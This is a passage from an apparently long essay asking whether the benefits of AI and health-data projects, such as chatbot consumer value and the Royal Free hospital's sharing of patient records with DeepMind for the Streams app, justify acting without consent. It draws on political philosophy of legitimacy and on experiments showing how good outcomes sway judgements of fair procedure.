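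Surveys can also put a price on what users gain. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment. Each person's offer was chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would need $124.50 for the month, or $172 billion a year across the country. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* later put the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion.

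This is a careful estimate of a large benefit, although it rests on a hypothetical question. The benefit is very unevenly spread. The median user would give up the tools for about $11 a month, so a minority of keen users accounts for most of the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they did not attempt a full welfare analysis, which would include companies' profits and effects on other people. An illustrator who has lost commissions to AI doesn't appear in the figures unless she uses a chatbot herself, and then they include only the benefit she gets from using it.

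The $172 billion measures what people would lose if they had no AI chatbots at all, so it isn't an attributable benefit either. A better survey for this purpose would ask how much money people would want in exchange for switching to a chatbot trained with permission, or for having waited another year for the one they use. Most people would presumably want much less for either than for losing chatbots altogether.

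### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

A case from London tests the method more fully, because a regulator ruled on the lack of patient agreement and researchers later measured the benefit. In September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust, signed an agreement for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records. According to Inside Privacy, the records contained identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind used them to test Streams, a phone app that alerts hospital staff when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

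Streams contained no AI. It applied a simple decision tree used across the NHS, according to an audit that Royal Free London published. But its makers defended it much as companies now defend AI. DeepMind's *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* opens with the dozens of people who die preventably in British hospitals every day. The trust argued that it needed real records to check that the app was safe, and that no responsible hospital would use an untested system on patients.

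Fiona Caldicott (2016), then the National Data Guardian, an adviser on the use of patients' information, accepted that such apps could help patients, but warned the trust that without openness and public trust the full benefits would not arrive and "harm may be done". ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* quotes a later letter in which she concluded that the trust had transferred the records to test the app, not to provide direct care.

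In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. According to her office's announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), patients had not received adequate notice and would not have expected this use of their records. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit.

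Denham also thought that the benefit had not required the breach. In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, she welcomed the positive results the trust had reported, but wrote that the shortcomings "were avoidable". She was not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records. The trust had assessed the privacy risks only after DeepMind had the data, though it could easily have done so before. She expected the trust to make the changes and carry on with its work.

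Streams did carry on, and the 2018 audit found that the trust was by then using it lawfully. In 2019 the regulator said it had no outstanding concerns about how the app handled data. A lawful version of Streams was therefore possible, so the breach added at most the benefit of testing sooner, and perhaps more thoroughly, than the law allowed.

How much that was worth depends on how well Streams worked. At the launch of their partnership, Royal Free London and DeepMind predicted that it would help to reduce preventable deaths and free more than half a million hours a year for patient care. Research teams that included DeepMind staff later evaluated Streams in two studies. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) covered patients who arrived as emergencies with acute kidney injury. *Implementation of a Digitally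 Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) covered patients who developed it in hospital. Both studies compared the Royal Free before and after it introduced Streams, then compared the changes with those at Barnet, a hospital in the same trust that did not have the app.

Neither team found a step change in the main outcome, which was whether patients' kidneys had recovered by the time they left hospital. Staff did get better at spotting the condition, missing 3.3 per cent of emergency cases afterwards compared with 12.4 per cent before, though the researchers had no such figures for Barnet. Among patients already in hospital, the average cost of a stay fell by £2,123 more than at Barnet, excluding the cost of the technology. The plausible range for that estimate was wide, from about £200 to £4,000.

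The results for deaths were also imprecise. The estimates suggested fewer deaths among emergency patients and slightly more among the others, but both were compatible with no effect. The trust had introduced Streams along with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol, so the researchers couldn't tell which part had helped. Some of the benefit would have come without DeepMind, because NHS England had already told hospitals to build the same detection algorithm into their laboratory systems.

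The actual benefit was quicker recognition of kidney injury and perhaps cheaper care. If the trust had informed patients and shared fewer records, it would probably have had nearly the same benefit somewhat later, though how much later is unclear. MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reports that Google eventually withdrew the app, so a delay would have mattered more than it would for a longer-lived product. The harms were that 1.6 million people, many of whom would never need a kidney alert, lost a say over their medical records, and that trust suffered the damage Caldicott had feared.

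It is hard to show clearly that the benefits of Streams depended on skipping agreement. DeepMind admitted that, in its determination to have a quick impact, it had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, when patients and the public should also have helped shape it. "We got that wrong," the company wrote. The preventable deaths it cited were a good reason to build the app, but to justify the haste it would have needed evidence that a few months' delay would lead to more deaths, and the evaluations did not provide it.

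## Decide whether benefits can give a right to act without consent

If the studies of Streams had found that the app saved fifty lives in the months a lawful process would have taken, all fifty would count as attributable benefit. A patient whose records went to DeepMind could be glad about that and still ask what gave the hospital the right to send them. She might not accept the benefit as an answer.

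Philosophers have long argued about her question, mostly in connection with governments, which also greatly benefit people who never agreed to them. The answer depends largely on which kind of right a defender of AI claims. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977), Joel Feinberg distinguishes a liberty from a claim-right. A person is at liberty to do something if she has no duty to refrain from it. A claim-right adds duties on other people, such as a duty not to interfere. Governments go further and claim a right to create new duties and to punish those who ignore them.

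AI companies usually claim only a liberty to act without consent, meaning that they wrong no one by copying a book or running a risk. But if a novelist has a claim-right over her book, the company has a duty not to copy it. Anyone defending the copying must then show that its benefits remove this duty or outweigh it.

### Useful institutions and unwilling people

*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) gives a simple reason to think that benefits can't create a right to act without consent: justifying a state is different from showing that it is legitimate. To justify a state is to answer the anarchist by showing that a state of that kind is morally acceptable and better than having none. Legitimacy is the exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them obey, and to use force if they don't. Simmons finds this distinction in John Locke, who gave general reasons for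 having limited government but also required each subject's consent before anyone could rule him.

His analogy is with a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful, and may treat its willing customers impeccably, but none of this entitles it to make you a customer and bill you. That right has to come from something that happened between you and the firm, such as your placing an order. Likewise, a person doesn't gain a right to direct you by giving you many benefits you never asked for.

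Simmons calls the first kind of judgement generic and the second transactional. A generic judgement weighs an institution's effects on people as a whole, while a transactional one may come out differently for each person. Arguments about AI often confuse the two. The $172 billion that American users would want for giving up chatbots bears on the generic judgement, but the novelist's complaint is transactional. A defender could prove that AI's total benefits are large without answering her complaint.

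Locke thought that any number of people could form a government among themselves because this "injures not the freedom of the rest", who stay as they were. That is a useful test for companies too. A company that sells a chatbot to willing customers leaves everyone else much as they were, apart from the competition that people in a market have to put up with anyway. But copying a novel without asking makes the novelist a supplier against her will, and exposing people to a risk of catastrophe changes everyone's situation.

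The main rival to this view comes from Immanuel Kant. As Simmons reconstructs the argument, people cannot enjoy their rights securely without a state, and everyone has a duty to respect other people's rights, so everyone has a duty to join a state and accept its laws. Because nobody is entitled to refuse, the state does not need anyone's consent. One could argue similarly that everyone has a duty to help the sick and AI is the best hope of curing them, so authors have a duty to let companies train on their books.

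The reply is that states can function without everyone taking part. A person who stays out can still respect her neighbours' rights and help the needy. If a state or business really would collapse without unwilling people, Simmons takes that as a reason to deny that it may force them to take part, while a defender would take it as a reason to force them. This applies to the claim that nobody could build a large model if every author had to agree. Even if that claim is true, it shows only how much the companies need from authors.

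He allows that people must join if that is the only way to fulfil another of their duties. But a novelist with a duty to help the sick can give money to a hospital instead.

By this standard, as Simmons accepts, no existing state is legitimate, and this raises a more awkward objection. Thomas Senor's 1987 paper *What If There Are No Political Obligations?* attacked an earlier version of the position. Senor imagines Jane, an anarchist who lives under a government much like that of the United States, avoids its services where she reasonably can, and is jailed for refusing to pay tax. If the government had no right to her money, he argues, jailing her was unjust, and since it threatens everyone else with the same treatment, it can hardly be a just government. So it makes little sense to praise good governments while denying their right to rule.

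Simmons can answer that a government without a right to rule may still do what anyone may do, such as stopping a rapist. Senor anticipated a reply like this, pointing out that if anyone may punish a car thief, vigilantes and a representative of the Boy Scouts have as good a claim to do it as the police.

That is a serious problem for a theory of the state. A standard that every government in the world fails may well be the wrong one for governments, which have to make rules for everyone in a territory. But the objection is much weaker for companies, because a business can deal only with people who are willing. Nearly all bakeries meet that standard, for example, since they buy their flour from suppliers who choose to sell it.

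### Knowing better

Good results could also give someone a right to act if the person who lacks a say would do better by deferring. Joseph Raz revises and defends an account of this kind, the service conception of authority, in *The Problem of Authority*. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one person has authority over another to the extent that the second is more likely to do what she already has reason to do by following the first person's directives than by following her own judgement.

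A pilot landing in fog has reason to avoid other aircraft, and the controller can see them when she can't, so she does better by following his instructions. She shouldn't weigh those instructions against her own guesses, because he has already taken the other aircraft into account. In *Just cause you're smarter than me*, whose full title denies that being smarter gives you a right to tell me what to do, Kenneth Himma quotes Raz's explanation that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

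The thesis doesn't depend on consent, so it appeals to anyone defending a useful institution that never asked for it. But it demands more than a large total benefit, because obeying must help the person who obeys act better on her own reasons. A company could not use it to justify the novelist's loss on the grounds that the loss helped cure somebody else.

Himma's title is also the standard objection. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, illustrate it with a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You care about her, have an excellent record as an investor, and would manage her money scrupulously. She would probably end up richer, but you still have no right to take over her bank account.

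Raz answers this objection by attaching a second condition to the thesis. On some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well, and on these nobody gains authority by knowing better. How a friend spends her own money could easily be one of them. But this condition doesn't help a company much, because whether to license one's novel or share one's medical records seems to be the same sort of matter.

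Critics have also doubted whether good results can explain the authority of elected governments. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot be the whole explanation. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* rejects the normal justification thesis as a test of when a democracy is legitimate. A resident may obey a council's silly parking rule because the council won an election, without believing that it understands parking.

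The bigger problem for AI companies is that the thesis concerns a different kind of right. Raz asks how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", so his thesis is about the right to give directives. A company gives no directives when it copies a novel or runs a risk at other people's expense. Whether the novelist would do well to obey the company is irrelevant to whether it may copy her book.

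Where there are directives to follow, the thesis may even give others authority over the company. Suppose a public body with good scientists can judge better than a company whether a new model would help someone make a pathogen. The company has strong reason not to cause an epidemic, and it will act on that reason more reliably by following the body's instructions than by trusting its own staff, who want to ship the product. The public body then has authority over the company. If the company's staff are the better judges, the body lacks that authority, at least on this question, but that wouldn't give the company a right over the people it endangers.

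### Accuracy and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt write about AI systems that come closer to giving orders, such as those that decide who gets a loan or bail. They complain that researchers have spent years studying whether automated decisions are fair and accurate but have largely neglected the prior question of what entitles anyone to make them.

They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who distinguishes between who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Legitimacy concerns who holds the power, while accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how they use it. Even if a passer-by would set the same bail as a magistrate for the same reasons, only the magistrate has the right to set it.

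Stone and Mittelstadt find this confusion in well-known work, including that of the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who argued that automation threatens the legitimacy of government agencies. Calo and Citron reasoned that legislatures delegate power to agencies for their expertise and efficiency, and that officials who don't understand their own software lose both. Stone and Mittelstadt object that this makes legitimacy depend on the wrong thing, because it suggests that a fast, accurate system would be legitimate as long as the people running it understood it, whoever they were.

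This is a little harsh on the earlier writers. Frequent errors can be a good reason to take power away from someone even if a lack of errors is no reason to give it to them. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that one of the papers they criticise treats accuracy, efficiency and fairness as necessary for legitimacy without claiming that they are enough. They also accept that a decision-maker who breaks the limits on a power acts illegitimately. They worry about what happens when researchers discuss only these conditions, because a company that has fixed its error rate may then think it has nothing more to justify.

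They also find that some writers confuse legitimacy with perceived legitimacy. They argue that public belief is an especially poor guide to whether automated decisions are legitimate, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies keep their systems' workings secret.

They doubt that consent can entitle someone to decide for others when the stakes are high. They discuss COMPAS, a tool from the firm Northpointe that American judges have used to assess defendants' risk before trial. COMPAS gave a private company influence over a decision that had belonged to the state, and a defendant can't take his case to a court that doesn't use it. They place more hope in democratic authorisation. Lawmakers needn't design the software, just as they needn't set each insurance premium, but they can decide who may hold the power and within what limits.

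The paper defines power very broadly, as the ability to make decisions on one's own that affect other people's interests. A supermarket that opens opposite a grocer has power in that sense. Stone and Mittelstadt avoid concluding that it needs the town's approval by assuming that existing law has already legitimated ordinary commercial powers, so only new relations of power need fresh authority. Their argument therefore depends heavily on which relations count as new. A bank probably changes something important when it lets an outside firm's model decide who gets a mortgage, but probably not when it buys a faster computer.

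### Conquest, habit and need

A defender might reply that hardly any institution began with everyone's consent, and that people rightly value many of them. David Hume made this argument against Locke's followers in the eighteenth century, in *Of the Original Contract*. He observed that almost every government on record began in usurpation or conquest. He called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but thought it had existed so rarely that governments must also have some other basis. Even in the Revolution of 1688, which his English readers liked to think of as a nation choosing its king, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million.

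On his account, people obey a new ruler at first out of fear, gradually get used to the ruler's family, and eventually regard a conqueror's descendants as their lawful princes. He thought that anyone who traced the ownership of a house or a field back far enough would also find some fraud or injustice. A defender of AI could say much the same about the novelist's publisher, or the country whose courts protect her.

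This may defend a right, or it may only explain why people stop objecting. Hume is clearly only explaining when he reports that subjects accept a ruler because they think long possession has given him a title, since they could be wrong. But he also argues that they ought to obey, because society can't survive without magistrates, and magistrates are no use if people ignore them. Locke's followers reply that the duty comes from a promise. Hume asks why anyone should keep a promise, and finds no answer except that society couldn't survive if people didn't. Since the same need supports both duties, it is simpler to base obedience on that need directly.

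At the end he also tries to derive what is right from what people believe. He claims that general opinion is the only standard in moral questions, and that hardly anyone outside England believed governments needed consent.

That last step is the weak one. Simmons, arguing against social scientists who equate legitimacy with belief in it, points out that oppressed people have often come to believe in the rights of those who simply held irresistible power over them. If belief were enough, a government could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. One of Hume's own examples also shows that people can acquiesce without consenting. He imagines a usurper whose well-drilled troops keep the country quiet for ten or twelve years while the people hate him. Hume denies that they have consented to his rule.

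A follower of Hume can drop the appeal to opinion and keep the much better argument from need. But that argument requires AI to be necessary, and AI companies can mostly show only that it is useful. People had courts, harvests and hospitals before they had large language models. If civil life would now collapse without a company's product, the company would have a real argument for being allowed to continue, but it would also have created an alarming dependence without asking anyone.

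Two details of the essay make it even less helpful on training data. Hume gives present possession more weight in politics than in private property because changing a government causes such disorder. Making a company pay for books won't start a civil war, as deposing a king may. He also gives up on tracing old titles because human affairs don't allow such an exact enquiry. That enquiry is often feasible for training data, since many of the writers are alive and court records show that Anthropic got its pirated copies from particular websites. His point is stronger for the billions of web pages whose owners nobody could now find.

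The passage of time also does little to justify imposing a risk. A nation can get used to a conqueror, and his grandson may be a decent king, but getting used to a danger doesn't reduce it.

### Owing a fair share

Suppose the novelist uses a chatbot every day to check her plots. It may seem somewhat hypocritical of her to enjoy the product while complaining about how the company made it. The principle of fair play offers an argument for this reaction. Simmons, in *The Principle of Fair Play*, traces its first concise statement to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in 1955. Under this principle, when people carry on a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have kept the rules have a right to expect the same from others who benefited.

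John Rawls developed Hart's principle of fair play in 1964. In his version, the scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and need nearly everyone's cooperation to work. It must also be possible to enjoy the results without doing one's part. Rawls limited the obligation to people who had accepted the benefits, whereas Hart had applied it to anyone who had received them.

Simmons gives the example of a community that bans lawn-watering in the evening to keep up its water pressure. A member who enjoys the pressure but waters his lawn anyway is taking advantage of his neighbours, even if he never promised to obey the ban and the pressure would have held with half of them watering.

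Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example in which your neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the district and assign each resident one day a year to run it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. After 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thinks it obvious that you don't have to give up your day. If you did, anyone could put you under an obligation by providing something you liked and then demanding that you help.

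The difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it resolves many such cases. Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him much stronger and more intelligent. Simmons would have benefited, but he would not have accepted anything. To accept a benefit, a person must have wanted it when it came, tried to get it, or at least not tried to avoid it.

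That leaves it unclear whether Nozick's listener accepted the benefit, since he did open the window. Senor reports a helpful distinction from Simmons's earlier book between benefits that are easy to avoid and those that people can escape only with great inconvenience. People generally just receive the second kind, such as music in the street. A better hurricane forecast also belongs there, because no one can sensibly refuse to have the warning on the radio improved. A chatbot with a login page is easy to avoid, and people who use one have usually accepted the benefit.

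But that is not enough to excuse the company. Hart says the duty is owed to the other people who cooperate. A subscriber who has paid her monthly fee has arguably done her share already, and if she owes anything more, she owes it to fellow contributors. Suppose the neighbours had stolen their loudspeakers from a shop. The residents who listen might still owe one another a turn at the microphone, but the thieves would owe the shopkeeper his loudspeakers, even if the whole street, including the shopkeeper, enjoyed the music.

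If anything, fair play counts against some of the companies. Copyright works a little like the ban on evening watering. Most people buy books instead of copying them, which helps writers afford to write more. A company that pirates books benefits from that restraint without showing any itself. The complaint is weaker where the law permits the copying, because the exceptions are part of the rules everyone else follows.

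A company could reply that copyright is an unjust scheme, and that Rawls's version of the principle of fair play applies only to just schemes. Simmons rejects that condition. He thinks that even members of a criminal conspiracy can owe it to one another to do their part, and that a member who receives a fair share of the benefits can't escape his obligation by pointing to others who don't. Companies that rely on copyright to protect their own software would be in a poor position to make this argument.

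### Breaking into a cabin

A benefit can sometimes justify acting without permission. Feinberg describes a backpacker who is caught in a mountain blizzard and finds a cabin locked and boarded up for the winter. He smashes a window, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food, and burns the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks he does nothing wrong, even though he has plainly interfered with someone else's property.

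To explain this, Feinberg uses a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A person infringes a right when he acts against it, and violates it only if acting against it is wrong. The hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it.

Some philosophers would say that the hiker infringes no right. On their view, the owner's right, stated in full, would include an exception for blizzards, so the owner has no grievance. Feinberg replies that the hiker must pay for the window, the food and the furniture, which would be hard to explain if no right had been at stake. The owner might deserve sympathy or even charity, but these are different from compensation. A critic could answer that people should sometimes pay for damage simply because they gained from it. A court or a company board doesn't need to settle that dispute, since the hiker pays on either view.

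Stone and Mittelstadt give a similar political example. The apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but it acted permissibly when it enforced the law against murder, because preventing murder was reason enough. Enforcing that law did not make the government legitimate. Likewise, the blizzard excuses the hiker's three days in the cabin but does not give him a right to return in July.

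His case is persuasive because he would probably have died otherwise, he had nowhere else to go, he couldn't ask the owner, and money could repair the damage. Few people would defend him if he had passed an inn with vacant rooms and broken into the cabin to avoid paying for one. Anthropic was closer to that position when it pirated books it could have bought.

The best argument for a defender of AI is still that there is an emergency. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day are a kind of emergency, and a laboratory that had to use patients' records at once to find a treatment in an epidemic might be in the same position as the hiker in the blizzard. Training a general chatbot probably doesn't qualify. Even the laboratory would owe something afterwards, and it is often possible to pay people later when there was no time to ask them first.

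Risk to life is a harder case, because a life can't be replaced the way a cabin owner's chairs can. Feinberg extends the argument to it anyway. In another of Thomson's examples, an attacker drives a tank at you with an innocent child tied to the front, and you have an antitank gun and nowhere to hide. Feinberg thinks you may fire, but that you would infringe the child's right to life and have a strong obligation to make amends somehow to her parents.

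So an emergency can sometimes justify even killing an innocent person. But the person who fires that gun faces immediate death, and the parents are alive to receive whatever amends are possible. An AI company that builds a dangerous system is not usually defending itself against such an immediate threat. Its executives may compare a hostile country to the tank and say they must build the system first. Perhaps they are right, but that danger threatens everyone, and a government usually has time to decide how to respond on everyone's behalf. A company that decided alone also could not promise, as the hiker can, to make up for the damage.

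| Position | Training on data without permission | Imposing a grave risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons: good results justify an institution's existence but give it no right over a particular person | Usefulness gives the company no right over an author who has not agreed | Usefulness to the public gives no right over the people at risk |
| Raz: authority comes from helping people act on their own reasons | Little bearing, because copying is not a directive | May give a competent regulator authority over the company |
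| Hume: time and social need support institutions that began in force | Weak support, because the practice is recent, society can do without it, and many owners are traceable | No support from habit, which does not reduce the danger; need would have to be extreme |
| Hart and Rawls: those who accept benefits owe their share | Users may owe fellow contributors something, but the company still answers for wrongful copying | No duty for people who merely receive benefits, and no excuse for the company |
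| Feinberg: an emergency can justify infringing a right | Permissible only if the copying was necessary to avert a serious harm, and the company must then pay | Permissible at most against a comparable and immediate threat; compensation may be impossible |

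## Check how far good results change people's view of a bad procedure

Good results may persuade people that a company was entitled to act, even if those results don't give it the right to do so. Anyone who defends the company by citing public approval rather than benefits is relying on this effect. Experiments can partly test whether good results change perceived legitimacy in this way. They can't show that the company was in the right, but a regulator who hears that the public is content needs to know whether people approve of how the company acted or only like what it made.

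### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, has argued since 1990 that people accept unwelcome decisions if they think the process was fair. He found that people who thought so were willing to obey the law even when they came out worse off, according to *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022). Researchers in this tradition usually ask whether people could give their side, whether the authority was consistent, and whether it treated them with respect. A driver may pay a speeding fine without much resentment if the officer was polite, heard her out, and would have stopped anyone else going at that speed.

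If this holds for AI, a company that had consulted authors might have won over even some of those it disappointed. The theory offers less support for defending companies that consulted nobody, because people who judge by the process may still object to a bad process however good the product is.

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, accept that people care about fairness but argue that researchers have greatly overestimated what a fair procedure can do. Most studies had asked people how fair a process seemed and whether they accepted the result, and found that the two answers were correlated. But people may call a process unfair because they lost. To find out what the procedure itself does, an experimenter has to change it. They surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness in 2009 and found only 52 that reported experiments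 of this kind. Only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

The team therefore ran 27 experiments of its own, and later one more on a national sample. In 18 of the 27, participants read a vignette, a short description of an imagined situation. For example, their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools, and they said which result they wanted. They then read what was decided and who had decided it, which might be local politicians, expert administrators or citizens voting in a referendum. Finally, they rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

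The other nine experiments used real money. The researchers gave school classes around Gothenburg an average of about $290 each, which a class could donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a celebration. The students argued about it for about twenty minutes and stated their preferences. Each class then reached a decision by a procedure the researchers had assigned at random, such as a direct vote or a decision by experts.

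In all 27 experiments, outcome favourability (how far the decision gave people what they wanted) had a larger effect on acceptance than the procedure did. Among travellers recruited at Gothenburg's central station, a favourable decision raised acceptance by 0.397, while holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts raised it by 0.097. The explanatory variables run from 0 to 1, so each figure compares one alternative with the other. In the national sample of 1,001 Swedes, who considered a local ban on begging, a favourable decision raised acceptance by 0.416. The effect of a referendum instead of a council vote was 0.024, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

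The procedure affected how fair people thought the process was, and the result did too in 25 of the 27 experiments. In the begging experiment, getting the preferred result raised perceived fairness by 0.258, about twice as much as holding a referendum did. This helps explain why earlier researchers found such close links between perceived fairness and acceptance. Similarly, when contented users say that an AI company behaved fairly, they may partly be reporting that they like its product.

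However, results mattered less when real money was involved. Students who only imagined choosing between charity and a celebration showed outcome effects of just over 0.5. In classes that had the money and used the same kinds of procedure, the effects were between about 0.15 and 0.26. The comparison is rough, because the imagined versions had only about 60 participants each and the real classes had discussed the choice first. Still, it suggests that imagined scenarios can exaggerate how much people judge by results.

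Cheating also mattered more than the choice between respectable procedures. In one field experiment, the experimenters accepted the vote in some classes, but in others they said they favoured the losing option and made the class vote again. Respecting the vote raised acceptance by 0.135, the largest effect of procedure in any of the nine field experiments and more than half the effect of getting the preferred result (0.249).

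Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found that results matter more than influence, in two 2017 survey experiments on the general population. People who got their way found the decision much more acceptable, but having influence over it generally made no difference. In the abstract of a related conference paper, *The Legitimacy of Collective Decisions*, Arnesen predicted that influence would help as well. The findings fit Engel's conclusion that people want a say mainly to get the result they prefer.

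Procedure still matters, though. In *Matter of Life or Death*, 1,243 participants in a Finnish experiment judged ways parliament might decide about euthanasia. The result mattered most to them, but they also thought the process more legitimate when experts and citizens took part. In *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, Rasmussen and Reher (2022) found in survey experiments in Britain, the United States and Germany that governments got less credit for consulting interest groups when some kinds of group took part more than others. An AI company that consulted only its business customers would probably get little credit for it.

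### Algorithms, appeals and race

Martin and Waldman studied how people judge decisions that companies leave to algorithms. They ran nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 Americans, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read 20 to 30 vignettes and moved a slider to show how much they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate". The slider ran from −100 to 100, though participants couldn't see the numbers.

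The decisions ranged from which songs an app suggests to whether an insurer pays a claim or a grocery store hires an applicant. Some surveys varied whether the result was good or bad for the person. Some added that the program had partly relied on the person's online activity, the day of the week, or race and ethnicity. Others described a safeguard: the company would notify people that a program had made the decision, assess the program's impact, pay for a yearly audit, hire a professional to oversee the program, or let people appeal to a review board.

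In the survey that varied only the type of decision and its result, a bad result lowered ratings by 43.90 points. Of the safeguards, only an appeal helped much. Impact assessments did no better than a mere notice and sometimes did worse, and audits made little difference. The average ratings show how results, appeals and race combined:

| What participants read | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
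| The decision and its result | 33 | −4 |
| The same, with a right to appeal | 36 | 18 |
| The same, but the program used race | −34 | −44 |
| The program used race, with a right to appeal | −25 | −33 |

An appeal closed about half the gap between good and bad results. When the program had used race, an appeal recovered only about ten points, and a good result didn't help much either. Participants thought much less of a program that used race and gave a good result than of one that gave a bad result with no mention of race.

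Comparing these averages is a little risky because some come from different groups of people. But Martin and Waldman also ran two surveys of algorithmic decisions that each varied both the result and the use of race. Compared with using online activity, using race lowered ratings by 42.39 points in one survey and 39.62 in the other, while a bad result lowered them by 15.19 and 16.68. Even using the day of the week lowered ratings more than a bad result did. Using race had about the same effect, 40.26 points, in a survey where humans made the decisions, so the objection was not mainly to computers.

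Martin and Waldman conclude that policymakers should consider limiting what algorithms may use, instead of relying on notices and other procedural safeguards. That is sensible as far as public opinion goes. But an audit may catch mistakes even if the public ignores it, so public indifference is a weak reason to abolish audits.

The same researchers came closer to the dispute over training data in a companion study of government decisions, such as which potholes to repair and which prisoners to release on parole. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), had 294 people rate decisions by a program and 305 rate decisions by humans. In some vignettes, the information behind the decision came from an agency that had gathered it for that purpose. In others, it came from people's online browsing. Using browsing data lowered ratings by 8.33 points when a program decided and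 by 22.76 when humans did. (Their introduction describes the source of the data as making no difference, but their own regression results show a clear penalty.)

The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much better the results would have to be to make up for this. Each extra ten percentage points of mistakes lowered a program's score by 10.80 points. A program that used browsing data could regain what it lost by making about eight fewer mistakes in every hundred decisions. Human decision-makers would need to make about fifteen fewer. This is some of the best evidence for the defender, since it suggests that better results can make up for people's objections to how someone got the data.

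But using browsing data differs from copying a novel, since few people hope to earn a living by selling their browsing history. The vignettes also didn't mention whether anyone had agreed to the use. The exact numbers may not be very stable. In the study of government decisions, having a professional oversee the program raised ratings by 11.08 points compared with a notice alone, but in the surveys about companies it made no difference or lowered them.

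People's judgments of how Facebook removes posts also depended heavily on whether they agreed with the result. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed 93 American users four decisions each about posts on divisive subjects. They attributed the decisions to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users, and randomly varied whether the post stayed up. Participants then answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, and the researchers combined the answers into a score with a 20-point range.

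Each unit of agreement with the decision added 1.87 points, about the same as the difference between the highest-rated process, the expert panel, and the lowest-rated, the algorithm. So a user who wanted a post removed tended to think better of whoever removed it. One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the case, which is partly about the result, but the pattern was similar when the researchers analysed the questions separately. Pan and colleagues also point out that Tyler himself found many people treat legitimacy as much the same thing as getting what they want.

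The procedure can also change people's view of the results. Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany about the European Union's annual budget. Some read that politicians decided it, some that an AI system decided it alone, and some that politicians passed a budget proposed by an AI system. All saw the same division of the money. Yet people who read that the AI system decided alone thought the budget was less likely to achieve its goals than did people who read that politicians decided it.

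When politicians made the final decision on the AI system's proposal, participants rated the fairness of the process and the quality of the results about as highly as when politicians worked without AI. They still thought citizens had less say. The participants were volunteers and better educated than the average German, so the sizes of these differences may be different in the country as a whole. But a company may be disappointed if it expects people to ignore how it built a product and judge only how well the product works.

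### Why some wrongs resist good results

In Sweden, results mattered far more than procedures, while in the American surveys a good result did not make up for using race in a decision. These findings seem to conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. Esaiasson and colleagues mostly compared procedures that a decent authority might use, such as a referendum and a council vote, so people who lost had little to object to except losing. Martin and Waldman's participants had reason to think that the company was wronging somebody. The rigged vote in the Swedish classrooms was also a wrong, and there the procedure mattered more than usual.

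So good results may make up for a mediocre procedure in people's eyes, but not for a serious wrong. Racial discrimination is an especially demanding test because many people consider it wrong whatever it achieves. It is also a fault more in the reasons for a decision than in the steps that led to it. Failing to ask anyone's permission is a different kind of fault, and people may be more willing to overlook it.

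The studies also differ in who benefited. The Swedish participants either got what they wanted or didn't. In the American vignettes, a stranger got the job, so readers lost nothing by condemning how the company hired. Someone who got the job after a year out of work might be more forgiving. Many people who judge AI companies are more like that new employee, because they use the products every day. But a novelist who has no use for a chatbot gets no such benefit to weigh against the copying of her book.

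The questions were also different. Esaiasson and colleagues asked how willing people were to "accept and comply with the decision", while Martin and Waldman asked whether it was legitimate. People often comply with decisions they think are illegitimate, such as when they pay a parking fine they consider unfair. Evidence that good results make people comply with a decision therefore supports the defender less than evidence that good results make people see it as legitimate.

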